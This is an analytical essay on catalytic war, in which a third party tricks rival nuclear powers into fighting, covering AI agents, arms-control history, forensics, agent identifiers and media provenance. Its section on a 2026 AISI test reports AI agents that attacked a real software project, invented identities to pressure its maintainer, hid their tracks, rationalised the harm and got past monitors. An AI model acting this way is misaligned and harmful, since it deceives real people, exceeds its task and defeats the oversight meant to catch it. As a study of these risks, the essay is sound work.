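| An agent frames B to stop A and B from regulating its computers | The agent | Yes, and the agent is the third party |
| A trader tells an agent to make money, and it decides by itself to provoke a war scare | The agent | Yes, and the agent is the third party |
| A militant group orders an agent to frame B | The group | Yes, but the group is the third party and the agent is its tool |
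| An agent breaks into A's early-warning system to use its computers, and A blames B | Nobody | No, this is inadvertent escalation |
| An agent in B's armed forces exceeds its orders and attacks A | Perhaps the agent | No, because it belongs to B, like Kahn's rogue officer |

Some of Panda's examples don't fit his definition. He suggests that agents might "poke around in sensitive systems" and leave governments guessing who was responsible. If an agent did that only to find computing power, any crisis that followed would be a side effect, and a resulting war would not be catalytic, though it could be just as destructive.

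The trader's case is the hardest to classify in practice, because investigators would have to find out whether the trader had hinted at a war scare and whether the agent had planned one or caused it by accident. The agent's written reasoning might help, but a recent British investigation found that such reasoning can be a poor guide to what a model will do.

### The AI Security Institute's July test

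The investigation followed an incident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI had asked seven AI models to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It left internet access on and turned off the usual safeguards against misuse to see what the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

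In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. In another case, an agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

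AISI found no resulting harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that they did so to complete a difficult task. Faulty instructions had made the task look impossible in some runs, but they are only part of the explanation, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

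In October, AISI published a closer study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the attack on the maintainer in a setting with no connection to the real internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They also asked the model about the attack in separate conversations.

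With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued to attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. It often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave for this claim was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although real programmers use such assistants too.

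Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often attacked, even though they acknowledged the harm when asked. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have held back partly because it suspected that it was being tested. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, with safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than two of the company's earlier models.

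The July incident falls far short of an attempt to provoke conflict between two states. AISI had set the agent's goal, which had nothing to do with international politics. The agent tried to deceive people connected to a software project and failed, and nothing suggests that it was trying to cause a conflict. To provoke conflict between A and B, an agent would also need detailed knowledge of both, which small groups usually lack.

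The incident does provide evidence about the means, because an agent chose to deceive real people without being told to, invented identities and tried to cover its tracks. The October study also weakens Panda's reassurance about well-aligned agents, because a model that recognises a harm when asked may still cause it while working on a task.

An AI agent in a wargame could also provoke a real crisis. Researchers already have AI models play national leaders in simulated crises, and an agent assigned to provoke a war in one might act on real systems if it had internet access and thought they were part of the game. Something similar has happened in hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake.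 In each case, Claude gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. No one has reported a comparable mistake in a wargame.

### Detecting the agent and working out who controls it

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the agents' unsanctioned actions began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic took longer to find its four cases. It found three by searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as severe.

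Both organisations had detailed records of what their models had done. A self-sustaining agent running an open-weight model on rented servers would leave no such records with an AI company. Records can also mislead automated monitors. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

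Even a much more intensive search might not finish before A's leaders had to decide. Panda's fourth premise is therefore fairly plausible for an agent on its own servers and much less plausible for one that uses a hosted model.

Panda adds that finding the agent may not end the crisis, because A's frightened leaders may believe that B controls it. Suppose, again for illustration, that they think an agent controlled by B is 50 times as likely as one with no human in charge. Investigators then find that the agent pays its own bills from a wallet with no apparent owner, which is five times as likely if the agent is independent. The odds that B controls the agent are still 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. B's denial would hardly help, since a guilty government would also blame a rogue AI.

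A correct technical trace could make matters worse. If investigators had traced the July attack to its source, they would have reached the computers of a British government organisation, although no official had ordered the attack. Britain had no rival that wanted to treat the attack as grounds for a dispute. In a crisis between nuclear powers, A might refuse to believe that an attack from B's laboratory was a mistake, or might hold B responsible either way. An agent in B's laboratory would not be a third party, but A's leaders would face much the same problem if an independent agent attacked from servers it had rented in B.

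The first self-sustaining agent to provoke a crisis might be the hardest to recognise, because A's leaders would have little reason to suspect one. Once governments knew that such agents existed, they would take that possibility more seriously, but B would also find it easier to blame an agent for something B had done.

### The case for worrying about people instead

Nobody has reported an AI system that tried to start a conflict between states. Human provocateurs have existed for centuries, and many now have access to AI agents. AI Frontiers argued in June, before Panda's post, that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic dangers that involve human decisions.

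There seems to be no published reply that names Panda's post. He discussed the subject again a week later on the podcast *Frontlines & Backrooms* (2026). Two articles published since then are relevant to his argument but do not answer it directly. Slovic and Lin, whose warning about overloaded leaders does not assume malice, add that AI could speed up escalation and worsen leaders' blind spots. If they are right, a dangerous crisis could arise even if no AI system has a goal of its own.

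*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) is more dismissive of fears about rogue AI. Biddle points out that people were supervising the software that produced the false report about the Chinese ship. He thinks this kind of danger deserves more attention than imaginary ones. He also objects to treating the break-ins during AI companies' tests as signs of bad intentions, and compares them to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it.

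Biddle's comparison to a stray missile is a useful reminder that people set the tasks. But Mythos 5 invented false identities when someone blocked its way, which a stray missile does not do. An agent could provoke a crisis without malice if it treated the crisis as another way to finish its task.

Panda's claim is also more modest than the fears Biddle criticises. He says the possibility deserves theoretical attention and accepts that each of his scenarios is open to dispute. For now, humans are much more likely than AI systems to provoke a catalytic war, because some humans have shown that they want to set rivals against each other and no AI system has. But the record for AI is very short. Agents that can deceive strangers online for days at a time are new, and researchers have only begun to study how these agents behave when a task gets difficult.

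## Agreements and force postures that give rivals time to check

Whether the third party is a government, a cult or an AI agent, its plan fails if A's leaders discover their mistake before they act. A and B can make this more likely, without knowing who C is, by building forces that they don't have to use quickly and by agreeing in peacetime how to behave after an attack that neither understands.

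### Forces that can wait

Schelling described two ways to keep an enemy from destroying a retaliatory force in a surprise attack. One is to prevent surprise, with radars and satellites that give crews the few minutes they need to launch. The other is to make the weapons hard to destroy, by putting them in submarines, in hardened silos or on aircraft that are already flying. Either can deter a deliberate attack by a rival, so a defence ministry might buy whichever costs less.

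A force that depends on warning is useful only if its owner acts on the warning, and C may be trying to produce a false one. But the owner of a survivable force can demand much stronger evidence before striking (98 per cent certainty rather than 80, in the earlier example). Schelling thought such a force gave "double security", because B also becomes calmer when it knows that A can safely wait.

He also saw a conflict between this kind of safety and disarmament. Fewer weapons may mean fewer accidents, but a government with a small and exposed force has more reason to panic. Reliable communications and good guards are expensive, so a country that cuts its military budget may become easier for C to fool.

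Survivable weapons don't remove the danger if war plans still allow a quick launch. The United States has missile submarines at sea but keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads reach them. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a Chinese effort to acquire a similar ability. Submarines are also of little use if nobody can send them orders, so C might cause more alarm by interfering with A's command network than by threatening its weapons.

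Posture mainly protects against a strike made out of fear, and does little to prevent a later one meant as punishment.

### Reassurance after an incident

Schelling wanted the superpowers to prepare for "possible mischief by a third party". He thought they could verify that neither was treating the incident as the start of a war, even if they could not quickly find out what had happened.

If a bomb exploded in one of its ports, A might tell B that it did not know who was responsible, that it was keeping its bombers on the ground, and that it expected B to do the same. Even if B had sent the bomb, seeing B's bombers unloaded on the ground would give A evidence that B was not about to follow with an air attack. A would learn less about B's submarines, because neither side could show its submarines without making them vulnerable.

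In February 1960, Secretary of State Christian Herter suggested that observers could help verify during a crisis that neither side was preparing a surprise attack. Schelling liked the idea but noted that observers might also help an enemy aim its missiles, or reveal when some weapons were out of order. He proposed a small standby team in each country. When the hosts badly wanted to be believed, the team's members would look at whatever the hosts invited them to see and report home.

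Schelling also worried about how a scare would end. Suppose rivals A and B are both on high alert, each with 100 loaded bombers. If A unloads all of its bombers first, B has a temporary lead of 100. If they instead take turns unloading ten at a time, each checking that the other has done so before continuing, neither leads by more than ten. Schelling called this "synchronized relaxation" and wanted governments to think about acceptable schedules beforehand.

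If each round of checking in the bomber example takes two hours, the stand-down lasts 20 hours. C could attempt another provocation during that time, when both forces are on alert and, as Schelling pointed out, people are more likely to misread an accident. A shorter schedule would give C less time to do this, but it would require bigger steps and therefore more trust.

Schelling thought a really bad scare might push the superpowers into "crash disarmament", because they could no longer rely on the habits that had kept them calm. The Cuban missile crisis came two years later. The following summer, Washington and Moscow agreed to the much more modest step of setting up a direct link for written messages, which became known as the hotline.

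### Semenov raises the third party

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969, and the delegations moved to Vienna in April 1970. Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, negotiated for the Soviet Union, and Gerard Smith led the American delegation.

On 30 April 1970, Semenov asked for agreed measures against accidental and unauthorised launches, and for ways to make war less likely after a "provocative attack by a third party". This is Smith's summary, from a telegram quoted in an editorial note to Smith (1970), *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*. Semenov's one concrete example was a geographical limit on patrols by missile submarines. Such a limit might have helped against an anonymous missile, since each superpower would have had less reason to suspect the other if it came from waters both had agreed to avoid. But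 the limit would also have moved American submarines away from Soviet targets, which Moscow had reason to want anyway.

Three days before he raised the subject of a third party, Semenov worried the Americans by remarking that early-warning systems were improving, so missile silos might already be empty when an enemy's warheads arrived (Lambert, 1973, *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT*). On 12 May Smith asked whether he meant that a government should launch on the "possibly fallible" signals of such a system. Smith thought this hard to reconcile with any real concern about accidental launches, and said that the Americans emphasized survivable forces partly to avoid such a policy.

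General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, advised Semenov not to answer at once. He later complained to the American general Royal Allison that a military man should already know the answer. When Allison denied it, Ogarkov said the Soviets had taken their training doctrine from American manuals.

Some of the confusion was real. The American delegation suspected that the Soviets believed the United States had a launch-on-warning policy. It saw some deterrent value but also some danger in leaving them uncertain, and decided to correct the mistake. On 19 May Smith cited the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, who had told senators that launching on warning was "a very dangerous strategy". He invited the Soviets to make a similar statement. Semenov thanked him but did not make one, and a Soviet delegate later said that his side considered the question closed.

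The exchange exposed a weakness in the Soviet position. If Moscow feared that a third party might trick the superpowers into war, a joint renunciation of launch on warning would have been one of the most useful things to discuss. Semenov insisted that his remark about empty silos had nothing to do with accidental or provocative launches, but a well-timed provocation would be so dangerous because of plans to launch on warning.

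### The note at the concert

In early July the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, a memorandum from Moscow. It offered an early agreement to limit missile defences and reduce the danger of war from "accidental or unsanctioned use" of nuclear weapons, and left offensive missiles for later. The text, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*, does not mention third parties. But at a meeting on 7 July, Dobrynin told Kissinger that Soviet leaders had instructed Semenov to concentrate for a while on provocative as well as accidental attacks.

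At about that time, Semenov handed Smith a note at a concert in Vienna. According to John Newhouse's 1973 history of the talks, *Cold Dawn*, Moscow wanted the superpowers to act together to prevent a provocative attack if they discovered that somebody was planning one. If they were too late, they would punish the guilty country together.

Kissinger raised the note with Dobrynin on 9 July. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said it seemed almost to suggest "a form of alliance" against countries that had engaged in provocative acts. Before Kissinger had given the American view, Dobrynin said that the delegation in Vienna had written the formula, that he had doubted its wisdom himself, and that Moscow would drop the clause if the Americans disliked it. The delegation may well have chosen the wording, but Dobrynin had said two days earlier that the subject came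 from Soviet leaders. He also told Kissinger that Moscow's political interest was in having an agreement on provocative attack, whatever its individual clauses.

### How far the proposal was about China

China was the obvious third party. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and a KGB officer later asked how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. The clause that Newhouse described might have required the United States to help with such an attack if Moscow could show that China was planning a provocation.

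Nixon was certainly thinking of China. In June, Kissinger had reported that the Soviets wanted to limit missile defences to protection against attacks by third countries. The State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* records that Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside that sentence in the report. His note concerned missile defence, so it is better evidence of his general suspicion than of what Semenov's formula meant.

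The Soviets had other provocateurs in mind besides China. On 10 July the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the American ambassador that if "hotheads in Tel Aviv" wanted to provoke a major incident, he hoped Washington would cool them down. Soviet air-defence crews were then in Egypt, within reach of Israeli aircraft, so the fear was reasonable. Semenov's submarine example does not fit China either, because China had no missile submarines on patrol in 1970. Moscow probably wanted to avoid provocations by anyone and also saw a chance to isolate China.

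Washington had several reasons to decline. In January 1970 an American ambassador had assured a Chinese diplomat that the United States would not join "any condominium with the Soviet Union directed against China", according to the State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. A secret pact that summer would have broken that promise just as Nixon was trying to improve relations with Beijing. Britain and France, allies with their own nuclear weapons, would also have wondered whether the pact applied to them. Officials had already been cautious in May, when they had Smith revise his statement on accidental launches to avoid any hint of joint systems.

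Kissinger took the matter away from the delegates in Vienna partly to press for a summit meeting that year. He told Dobrynin that a question of such political importance belonged at a higher level. He also refused a separate agreement on missile defence, because the Americans wanted limits on offensive weapons too. The proposal therefore became part of a larger negotiation, and the record of 9 July contains no debate about whether joint action would prevent a catalytic war.

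There was a good argument against the joint-punishment clause, because it would have given each partner a reason to invent provocations. Moscow could have staged a Chinese attack, as it probably staged the shelling of Mainila, and demanded American help. A fourth country could have framed China and led both superpowers to attack it. The clause would have deterred a provocateur that expected the superpowers to identify it correctly, but it would have made blaming the wrong country more dangerous.

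### The duties of 1971 and 1973

The two governments dropped the joint action but kept duties to inform each other. On 30 September 1971 they signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the Accident Measures Agreement. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must act to reduce the chance of misinterpretation and may ask the other for information.

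The hotline was to carry the urgent messages, and on the same day the governments agreed to add satellite circuits to it. In June 1985, they signed an understanding that the duties also apply when terrorists or other unknown groups are involved in a nuclear incident.

In 1972 Moscow tried again with a broader treaty. Kissinger thought its first draft amounted to "a virtual U.S.-Soviet military alliance" that could be used to isolate China. With help from a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, he spent a year softening it. Under the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed in June 1973, the parties must "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if their relations appear to involve a risk of nuclear conflict, or if a quarrel between other countries threatens to cause a nuclear war between the superpowers. The preamble adds that better relations between them are not directed against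 anyone else. Kissinger called the result only "marginally useful", though he thought it gave the United States a kind of legal basis for opposing a Soviet attack on China.

The duties cover some provocations better than others.

| Provocation | Duty under the 1971 agreement | Duty under the 1973 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous nuclear bomb in a port | Notify at once | Consult if nuclear conflict seems possible |
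| Nuclear bomb that appears to be B's | Doubtful, if A thinks it has the explanation | Consult |
| Interference with both rivals' warning systems | Each notifies the other, if it could lead to war | Consult |
| Forged video of B's generals planning an attack | None | Consult, if A takes it seriously enough |
| Conventional bombing blamed on B | None | Consult, if nuclear conflict seems possible |

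The 1971 agreement requires notice of "unexplained" incidents, a term that fits an anonymous attack well. A victim that sends the notice also tells its rival that it has not yet decided who was to blame, which is the kind of reassurance Schelling wanted. But a good false flag gives the victim an explanation, and leaders who are sure that B bombed them may not think they owe B a notice.

Of the duties in the 1971 agreement, the duty to report interference with warning systems is the most promising against an attack on both sides. If a third party has broken into both rivals' systems, two reports within an hour of each other would suggest a common enemy. But to report, each government would have to admit to the rival it suspects that someone had penetrated one of its most secret networks. The agreement gives both governments a reason to do this, though neither can make the other comply.

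The duty to consult is broader, because it applies whatever the cause of the danger. It got an early test in October 1973, when the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might unilaterally send troops into the war between Egypt and Israel. Despite the agreement, the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world that night before answering him. The two governments kept exchanging messages, and the crisis soon passed.

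A narrow duty to notify can also leave out dangerous events. India and Pakistan agreed in 2007 to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, and the agreement did not apply because the missile was not a nuclear weapon. India admitted the mistake two days later, after Pakistan had made the incident public. Until then, Pakistan had no explanation from India, but it worked out where the missile came from and did not retaliate.

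### What the United States and China have written down

The agreements of 1971 and 1973 do not bind China. The American and Chinese governments have their own telephone links, but these have failed when needed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Axios reported in September 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said the two agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

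The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Both governments' written accounts of an earlier meeting, between President Biden and Xi in Lima in November 2024, include a narrower commitment that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

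None of these public accounts mentions a third party that sets out to provoke a war, but the incident channel could still help against one. If an AI agent attacked American networks from rented servers in China, Washington could ask Beijing to shut the servers down and preserve their records, and it would learn more from Beijing's response than from a denial. Whether officials would use the channel that way depends on what they count as an AI incident. An attack by an unknown attacker may not be recognizable as an AI incident until investigators have studied it, so a useful rule would require a call whenever AI might be involved.

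Human control helps less directly, by letting someone doubt an alarm, as the American commander did in 1961. But C usually aims to deceive people, and people were supervising the software that nearly sent American troops onto a Chinese ship. A president who controls the decision may still get it wrong with only ten minutes and a forged report.

### Denials, hoaxes and suspicious neighbours

B would deny the attack even if it were guilty, so a denial alone should not change A's mind. B's actions can be better evidence. Suppose A thinks B is 20 times as likely as a third party to be responsible, and B then lets A's observers into its bomber bases. If an innocent B would do this 80 per cent of the time and a guilty B 20 per cent (illustrative figures), the odds that B is guilty fall to 5 to 1. That is still a probability of 83 per cent, but the observers can also see whether anyone is loading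 the bombers, which A needs to know more urgently. An innocent B might refuse because it has secrets to protect. Schelling's answer was for both sides to accept temporary inspections on the same terms.

C could also attack the channel by sending a false message, cutting the link or making A doubt a genuine message. The caller who threatened President Zardari in 2008 shows that leaders cannot trust a phone call just because the caller gives a familiar name. The hotline is harder to imitate because it carries encrypted text between fixed terminals, though the security of any such link depends on how well each side authenticates messages. Officials are also more likely to notice a problem if they test the channel every day, as American and Russian operators have long done with the hotline.

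The hardest objection to answer is that when two powerful states promise to deal with provocateurs together, other countries will wonder whether they are the targets. This objection defeated the 1970 proposal. A frightened third country might build more weapons or look for an ally, and could gain a stronger motive to set the two against each other. India, Japan and Russia, for example, would all have reason to worry about a secret Sino-American pact.

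A promise to share information is less threatening than a promise to punish, and other governments can also promise to share information. France signed a notification agreement with Moscow in 1976, and Britain signed one in 1977. A pledge about terrorists or ownerless AI agents should be even easier to make, since no government has to see itself as the target. The pledge would become awkward if one side decided that an AI agent belonged to a government's intelligence service.

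## Tracing, authenticating and punishing provocations

Waiting helps A only if better evidence arrives in the meantime. Several defences are meant to expose C, stop its forgeries from passing as genuine, or deter it from acting. Many of them take days or longer to work, but C is most likely to succeed in the first hours.

### Nuclear forensics as a deterrent

The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) describes two uses of nuclear forensics that bear on catalytic war. A visible ability to trace a bomb raises C's risk of discovery, giving it less reason to act. After an attack, the analysis might clear B and prevent "war against the wrong party". American laboratories send their results to an Attribution Assessment Group, which combines them with intelligence and police evidence.

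The US government has not supported nuclear forensics steadily. Two agencies cut their funding for it in 2017 and 2018, as the Trump administration shifted its focus from nuclear terrorism to rivalry with Russia and China. President Trump signed a new directive on nuclear forensics on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The National Academies called the directive a good start but wanted a larger programme.

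The threat of exposure also applies to governments that might supply C. *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a state would not secretly give terrorists a bomb if it expected the United States to discover the link and retaliate. The Belfer Center describes a stricter proposal to hold states directly accountable for nuclear material that leaks from their stocks. This would encourage states to guard their material, but A would then punish B for an attack with material that C had stolen from B.

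The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think a supplier of nuclear material could not stay hidden, because few states have any and investigators identify the culprits in most of the deadliest terrorist attacks. But *Nuclear Attribution as Deterrence* finds that the technology for tracing such material is well developed but not foolproof. MIT Technology Review described a case in which American intelligence agencies, after ruling out the other known sources of some uranium, reportedly concluded that North Korea had supplied it. That method fails if the real source is not among the known ones.

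Nuclear forensics may also be too slow. Baxter (2015) estimates in *The False Hope of Nuclear Forensics?* that laboratories would need 21 to 90 days, at best, to produce useful intelligence about a bomb's origin. He compares this with how quickly governments retaliated after more than 260 major terrorist attacks between 1990 and 2004. The median was 12 days, or 10 days after attacks with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. But Baxter counted arrests as retaliation, and none of the attacks was nuclear, so his figures are weak evidence of how soon one nuclear power would attack another. Partial results would also come sooner, since responders could tell uranium from plutonium almost at once and a laboratory might rule out some sources within a week.

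Forensics offers some protection against punishing the wrong party weeks after a provocation, but almost none against a strike launched out of fear on the first day.

### Sharing evidence between rivals

B may hold evidence that would clear it, such as records from a server that C rented in B's territory. The Belfer Center's *Before the First Bomb Goes Off* proposes that countries agree on common procedures for nuclear attribution before an attack. In 2017, RAND researchers proposed an international consortium of independent experts, with no government members, to attribute cyberattacks, but nobody has set it up.

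Allies already publish joint findings, as the United States and Britain did about Turla. Rivals have done much less, though in 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange technical information about threats to their networks and to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for urgent questions. The Obama administration used that link in October 2016 to warn Russia about its interference in the American election.

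Sharing evidence would help most against a double-sided attack, in which a third party targets both rivals. A and B could send each other digital fingerprints of the malware they had found, without revealing which networks it came from. A guilty B might copy A's list and pretend to be a victim too. To prevent this, they could exchange encrypted lists and release the keys only after both lists had arrived. This would make A less likely to blame B, but no pair of rivals is known to use the method.

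### Identifiers and logs for AI agents

An investigator who finds an AI agent's traces still has to discover who was using it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, which they compare to a car's number plate, and linking the copy to a person or company. The link could stay secret until an authorised investigator asked for it. An identifier could also connect an agent to any helpers it creates, which matters if C splits an attack into small jobs among them.

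*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested combining identifiers with activity logs for use after an incident. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) specifies that the logs should include each agent's actions, intermediate results and messages to other agents. With such records, A could learn within hours that an agent in B's territory was working for somebody else.

Few AI agents identify themselves yet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers the public documentation of 30 widely used agents.

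| Practice | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented policy of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish stable identifiers and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| Sign each web request cryptographically | 1 |

Governments have begun to write standards for identifying AI agents. In February, America's National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). China issued its first national standard for connecting AI agents in June, which is meant to cut costs and improve security for businesses (Cao, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, 2026). The American intelligence official Doug Cossa has also called for agents to have digital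 identities, but said that US agencies did not yet share a single system (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). Flanagan writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that identifying agents was still a recurring problem at a recent meeting of the internet's main standards body.

C would have no reason to register its agents. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers, outside any identifier scheme, and have its agents pose as human visitors. Websites could refuse unregistered agents only if they could recognise them as agents. Chan and colleagues also warn that identifiers could be stolen, so C might use one belonging to a company in B. Identifiers would be more useful for explaining accidents, such as the British test in July 2026, than for catching a careful provocateur.

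### Signed media

Much of the effort against synthetic media focuses on provenance, a file's origin and history. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Under this standard, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of who made the file, how they changed it and whether they used AI. If someone later alters the protected parts, the signature should no longer match.

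A valid signature does not show that the scene in an image or video is real. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the signed record of a file's origin, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so a missing signature is not evidence of forgery. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends adding a watermark, which holds less information but can survive long enough to lead an investigator back to the full record.

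Social media platforms have often removed or ignored these records. In 2025 The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* described a test in which all eight platforms stripped the record from a signed AI video. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description viewers had to open. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a larger test with more than 200 AI images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* dates this test to March 2026. In July, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* counted signed records on only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22 per cent).

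The standard also has security flaws. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, replaced the timestamp on a signed image without detection. They also changed the location on a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location. C could use that flaw to make a genuine photograph of B's missile launchers on exercise appear to have been taken at the border. Google has since adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but they still advise against relying on the standard when the stakes are high.

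The European Union has required labels on AI content since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). *EU AI Content Labelling Rules Take Effect* (2026) explains that existing systems had until 2 December to comply. But C can use a tool that adds no label. Even universal signing would do little against a forged leak, because nobody expects a secret recording of B's generals to carry B's signature.

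### Verified messages and second sources

Signatures are more useful for public statements. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* (2025) explains how organisations can attach a verifiable record to what they publish. Before any crisis, a president's office could publish a code for checking its signatures, and then sign every official video. A forged ultimatum would fail the check, and a genuine denial would be harder to dismiss as AI-made. Some broadcasters, including Ukraine's public broadcaster, already sign their work, according to IPTC. But a signature only identifies the sender and doesn't show whether the sender is honest, and a stolen signing key would make C's forgery more convincing.

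Governments could also forbid any alert that rests on a single unverified source. The United States has long done something similar for missile warning, seeking confirmation from both satellites that detect a rocket's heat and radars that track the missile. If each system gives a false alarm in one test out of 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will give one in the same test only once in a million tests. But the errors would not be independent if C had broken into software that both systems use.

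No equally strict rule is known to cover alerts based on intelligence reports, but the case of the Chinese ship shows why one might help. An officer would have had to find a second source for the report about the cargo before anyone sent aircraft. Johnson suggests in his summary for the Modern War Institute that social media could serve as an independent check on government assessments. That seems risky, because a second source is useful only if C cannot easily plant false information in it, and in one of Johnson's own scenarios C floods social media with false images.

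Such a rule makes blame less likely to lead to force, because it stops leaders from acting on a forgery even if they believe it. But it also delays their response when the first report is true.

### Protecting nuclear command systems

Johnson recommends protecting nuclear command and early-warning systems against cyberattack, adding backup systems, requiring authentication codes for orders, and training crews to contain mistakes. NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence* adds talks between rivals to his list. Authentication codes prevent C from issuing a false launch order, and backup systems let A's leaders wait because they know they can still give orders later.

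Nuclear powers already use such codes and backups, but protecting the command network is not enough. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that AI tools elsewhere in the military, such as language models that help staff analyse a mission, can also influence nuclear decisions. C might find it easier to mislead one of those tools than to enter the command network.

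Rivals could also promise to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014 that the United States seek such an agreement with Russia, China and others, but they have not signed one. Johnson objects that a ban "would do little to preclude nonstate or state-sponsored cyber interference".

He is right that C would ignore the pledge, but A might still learn something from it. Suppose B is normally 20 times as likely as C to be behind an intrusion, and the pledge leads B to cut its own intrusions by three-quarters. B is then only 5 times as likely as C to be responsible. But A would need some reason to believe that B was keeping its word, which is hard to verify. If A wrongly decided that B had broken the pledge, it might also take the intrusion as a sign of war.

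### Threatening the real author

In 2010 the United States declared that it would hold "fully accountable" any state or group that helped terrorists obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. The policy does not specifically cover a country that frames another for an attack. A broader declaration could promise to punish whoever was really responsible, however long the investigation took.

That promise would give a state more reason to fear discovery. It might also help A's leaders wait, since they could tell angry voters that punishment would follow once they had proof. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) advises leaving the exact response vague because attribution is uncertain. The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* recommends that declared policy mention forensics in more situations. A government could do both by advertising its ability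 to trace a bomb without committing to a particular response.

Threatening retaliation does not deter a group that welcomes it. Suppose the group values retaliation at 20, so P is −20 in the earlier inequality, qG > dP + c. With the other starting numbers unchanged, dP + c falls from 20 to −1, which is below qG, and the plot becomes worthwhile. Better attribution makes it even more attractive. Governments can deter such a group only indirectly, by threatening its suppliers, but they can also try to make the plot harder and less likely to work.

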